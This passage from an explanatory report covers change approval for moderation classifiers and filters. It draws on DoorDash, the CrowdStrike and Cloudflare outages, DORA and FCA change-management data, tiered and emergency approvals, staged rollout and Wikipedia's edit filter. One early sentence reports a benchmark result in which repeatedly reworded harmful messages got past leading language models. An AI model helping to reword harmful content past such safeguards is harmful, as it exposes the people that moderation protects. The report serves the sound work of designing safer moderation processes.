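More recent experience at DoorDash suggests that the slow parts are detecting problems and having people label examples. Teams can use its no-code tools to test a changed workflow on past messages, but people have to check the results. Pereira considers about 1,000 examples a good number for a test, because people stopped answering carefully when her team asked for more. DoorDash relies largely on complaints to detect problems, such as the abbreviations that its classifier missed.

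Faster drafting can make approval the slowest stage. If a reviewer can handle 40 proposals a week and analysts using AI tools send 50, the backlog grows by ten every week. After ten weeks, 100 proposals are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review.

### Why platforms hurry

People whose posts are removed often reword them and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that after twelve rounds of rewriting, an average of 80.3% of harmful messages got past leading language models with their meaning still recognizable.

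A delay does more harm when abuse is spreading. Suppose harassers discover a misspelling that the classifier doesn't recognize, and use it in ten comments on the first day and twice as many on each following day. If the fix takes three days, they post 70 comments before it arrives, and if it takes ten days, they post 10,230. Real outbreaks slow down eventually, but in the early days, assuming that each day of delay does the same harm badly underestimates the total.

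Harassers can switch to another misspelling once the platform blocks the first, so responding quickly isn't enough to stop them. A narrow fix, such as adding a word to the blocklist, may be out of date within a day of going live, so it should get a quick review and expire soon. A broader fix, such as a new classifier, lasts longer but can do more harm if it is wrong.

### Fast changes that failed

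Computer security companies face the same pressure from opponents who adapt. Two of them let urgent configuration changes skip the gradual rollout they required for software, and the consequences were very large.

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. It released new versions in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it sent the patterns that the software looked for to everyone at once. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out two new patterns, one of which crashed Windows. It withdrew them at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

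CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a miscount. The definition of this type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. An automatic validator passed the new patterns because it checked them against the definition. Earlier tests had missed the error because they, like the patterns already in use, accepted any value for the 21st input. The July pattern was the first that made the software look for that input, which caused it to read past the end of its data.

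CrowdStrike released the patterns partly because the earlier ones had worked. But none of the earlier patterns had used one of the new inputs, so their success was no evidence about it. Similarly, a test on stored comments is no evidence about a new threshold if none of the comments score between the old value and the new one. A human approver who saw the same clean test results would probably have approved the update too, but a trial on a few hundred computers would have exposed the fault at once. Withdrawing the update didn't revive the machines that had already crashed, and the number online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

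Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its models scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, much as a moderation classifier scores a comment. The model depends on a file listing the traits to consider. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network because "bad actors change their tactics quickly" (Cloudflare, 2025).

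On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a program to list many traits twice in a file. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it crashed. Much of Cloudflare's traffic failed from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. On an older version of the software, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, which is equivalent to mass false removals in content moderation.

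Nobody had proposed a change to the bot detector that day, and the database change looked unrelated to it, so reviewers had no detector change to approve. A frozen baseline would have stopped the damage, because the servers would have rejected a file that nobody had released, but Cloudflare would also have had to give up its five-minute updates.

The next failure began with an urgent security fix. On December 5, 2025, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare began gradually raising the amount of each request that its firewall inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. That triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure lasted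 about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

The engineers had followed the written procedure when they used a kill switch, an emergency control for disabling a faulty rule, but nobody had used it on that kind of rule before. Emergency controls need as much testing as the settings they are meant to fix.

Cloudflare also had to partly undo the firewall change. Inspecting more of each request made the firewall stricter, so it blocked more legitimate traffic. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) announced a return to the old limit for paying customers, who could request the higher one. Free customers kept the higher limit because their false positives hadn't risen.

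These three failures can't show how often fast changes go wrong, because companies write post-mortems only about updates that fail. The failures also involved crashing software, which monitoring detects much sooner than a badly chosen threshold. But they show how much damage one unstaged change can do. In response, both companies chose gradual rollout and automatic checks over an extra approver for every change.

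### What surveys found about approval

The best-known evidence on approval and speed comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about their teams. It grouped the teams by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how often changes caused failures and how quickly the team recovered.

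Respondents at organizations that required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. An earlier book by some of the same researchers, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes, also linked outside approval to slower recovery from failures.

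The survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because each person answered it only once, so it can't establish whether the approval board or the poor performance came first. DORA observed that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would produce the same correlation even if boards did no harm. DORA also counts slow releases as poor performance, so a board that only caused delay would lower a team's rank. The survey didn't cover moderation errors, and respondents described their own teams. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, mostly among people who already knew DORA's preferred methods.

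Financial regulators have better data on what happened to individual changes. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes are riskier to begin with, but the FCA questioned how much protection the boards gave.

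The same review contains evidence for formal control. A smaller share of changes caused incidents at firms whose rules for changes had been in place for more than a year, and at firms that released smaller changes more often. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not.

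DORA accepts that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and recommends that a colleague on the same team review it, with automatic tests to catch mistakes. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still gives senior boards a role in business decisions that involve a trade-off. Raising the harassment threshold is such a decision, because somebody has to weigh insults against lost speech. Correcting a misspelled entry on a blocklist usually isn't, and a colleague can approve it in minutes.

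### Saving time, and what it costs

The easiest way to save time is to stop sending every change through the same queue. The invented platform might sort its changes like this:

| Kind of change | Who signs off | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold move within an approved range | Nobody new, because the head of policy has already approved the range | Minutes |
| A list edit that changes fewer than 100 outcomes a day | A colleague on the same team | One day |
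| A new prompt, a new model or any other threshold move | The head of policy | One week |
| An emergency change | The on-call approver, with full review to follow | One hour |

Approved ranges save the most time. If the range runs from 0.75 to 0.90, an analyst can move the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on the night an attack begins. The platform avoids missing 15,000 violations during a ten-day wait, but it removes 2,000 more harmless comments a day, and no one has judged whether that night's events justify this. The head of policy can reduce the risk by limiting how long the threshold may differ from its usual value.

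Sorting changes by risk gives proposers a reason to make their changes look small. An analyst could split one edit that affects 300 outcomes into four that affect 75 each. Software should therefore add up the outcomes that related edits change over a month before assigning an approver to the next one.

#### Emergency changes

An emergency change goes live before full review. Suppose a threat in a new coded phrase spreads on a Saturday night. An analyst writes a rule against the phrase and runs it on the last hour's comments. The on-call approver reads 50 matches and approves the rule, which goes live for 72 hours. Unless the head of policy approves it after a full review by Tuesday, the software restores the previous version. Staff also check a sample of the comments the rule removed, and if any were harmless, they search the rest and restore every harmless comment they find.

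Expiry makes the later review hard to skip. Warning the approver a day before a rule expires reduces the risk that a useful rule lapses during an attack.

If ordinary approval is slow, people will call ordinary changes emergencies. Financial firms in the FCA's review made more than 33,000 emergency changes in 2019. These were 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. About 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for other changes. The FCA noted that the true rate may be higher, because staff often make emergency changes during an open incident and may not record a second one. A platform can treat a rising share of emergency changes as a sign that its normal queue is too slow. DORA recommends making the normal process quick enough to use in an emergency.

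Some emergencies require looser filters. After a weekend earthquake, a filter for graphic images might remove photographs that families need to identify the missing. A platform that allows emergency changes only to tighten filters would leave those photographs down until Monday. The safest way to loosen a filter in an emergency is to roll back to a version that someone has already approved.

#### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

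Even an emergency change can go out in stages, because the worst faults become visible quickly. At the 5% stage, the invented platform applies the new version to about 35 comments a minute and normally removes one every three minutes. If a fault makes the new version remove everything, staff can see it within a minute. If it removes nothing, they have strong evidence of a fault after about 15 minutes. A slightly wrong threshold takes much longer to judge, because only 175 outcomes a day change at this stage and collecting 1,000 of them takes nearly six days.

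An emergency rollout could therefore spend 15 minutes at 5%, 15 minutes at 25%, and then reach everyone. For the tightening to 0.80, the half-hour delay leaves at most about 31 more violations up. The staged rollout avoids the kind of failure CrowdStrike had, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is right.

Automatic rollback shortens a failure further by restoring the earlier approved version as soon as a measurement crosses a limit. But the software can't always distinguish a broken rule from a working one. If removals suddenly triple, the new rule may be faulty, or it may be catching the attack it was written for. If the limit depends on appeals, harassers could also force a rollback by filing thousands of false ones. Automatic rollback is best kept for signs of technical failure, such as crashes, missing scores or a filter that removes nearly everything, with people judging the rest.

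The platform also has to decide what to do when a new configuration won't load. It can keep running the last version that worked, let every comment through, or hold every comment. For most platforms, the last working version is the best choice. DoorDash can also send messages to an outside vendor's slower model while its own classifier is down.

Cloudflare applied most of these remedies after its two failures. In its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), the company conceded that near-instant changes to the whole network are useful but "rarely necessary". It finished the work in May 2026. According to the final report on *Code Orange*, most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback, and a server that can't read a new file keeps the old one. In one of Cloudflare's systems, more than 50 staged releases started in seven days, so careful rollout can still allow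 frequent changes.

Safety work can also cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) reported that another outage, in February 2026, followed a change meant to automate a risky manual step. The change was part of the same repair plan.

#### People on call

Emergency changes can need approval at any hour, and covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. An approver on call at home costs much less, but has to judge a difficult rule after being woken at three in the morning, perhaps in a language or policy area they don't know well. The platform can make these decisions easier by letting on-call approvers accept only rollbacks, setting changes within approved ranges, and rules that expire.

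Staff also need access that works during a failure. In both of Cloudflare's outages, the company's own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed to make repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup routes into 18 important services and practiced using them in a drill with more than 200 staff. Each extra route could also be used to change the system without permission, so every use should trigger an alert and appear in the access log.

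### Wikipedia's edit filter

Wikipedia combines several of these remedies in one system and does much of the work in public. Its edit filter checks each edit against patterns before saving it. Trusted volunteers, called edit filter managers, write the patterns and choose whether the filter only records a match, warns the editor, or refuses to save the edit, a setting called "disallow". The software logs every match, according to Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation*.

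A manager normally sets a new filter only to log matches. Edits go through as usual while the manager reads the matches and counts the harmless ones. The manager can also run the pattern on past edits before saving it. If few harmless edits match, the manager can then set the filter to warn or disallow. Logging real edits without acting on them is the same technique as shadow mode.

*Edit Filters as part of Wikipedia's socio-technical infrastructure*, a university thesis, describes how managers also announce a new filter on a public noticeboard so that others can examine it and object. This is weaker than sign-off because the rule requires only a notice, not a second person's approval, but it is faster because a filter doesn't have to wait for a busy reviewer. It depends on enough people reading the noticeboard, which a company with three policy analysts can't count on.

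In urgent situations, Wikipedia's edit filter managers may set a filter to disallow edits without the usual testing and notice, and the process can be informal. On April 28, 2024, a manager posted filter 1304 on the edit filter noticeboard, described it as untested and probably in need of changes, and told colleagues to set it to disallow if necessary without asking. If a colleague had done so, two people would have been involved in the change, but neither would have tested the filter.

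The software limits the damage a hastily written filter can do. If a recently edited filter matches too large a share of recent edits, the software stops it from blocking edits but lets it continue logging. This would catch a pattern that accidentally matches almost every edit, but not one that wrongly blocks a few dozen newcomers a day. A large enough wave of vandalism could also trigger the limit and stop a good filter from blocking edits when it is most needed.

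The software records each version of a filter and the name of the person who changed it. Anyone can read this history for a public filter, and people whose edits were wrongly blocked can report this on a separate page. Managers hide some filters so that vandals can't read the patterns and work around them. The notice for filter 1304 asked colleagues not to discuss the details on the noticeboard. Experienced users outside the group can ask to review a hidden filter, but most people it affects can't check it.

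Old filters also accumulate. In spring 2024 the noticeboard showed 322 enabled filters and 46 stale ones, which had matched nothing in 30 days. Every filter adds to the work the software does before saving an edit, so the total number of conditions the filters may check is limited, and they were using about half of that limit. The limit gives managers a reason to delete filters they no longer need, but a filter for a crisis that has passed can stay in force until someone notices it. An automatic expiry date on urgent filters would solve that more directly.
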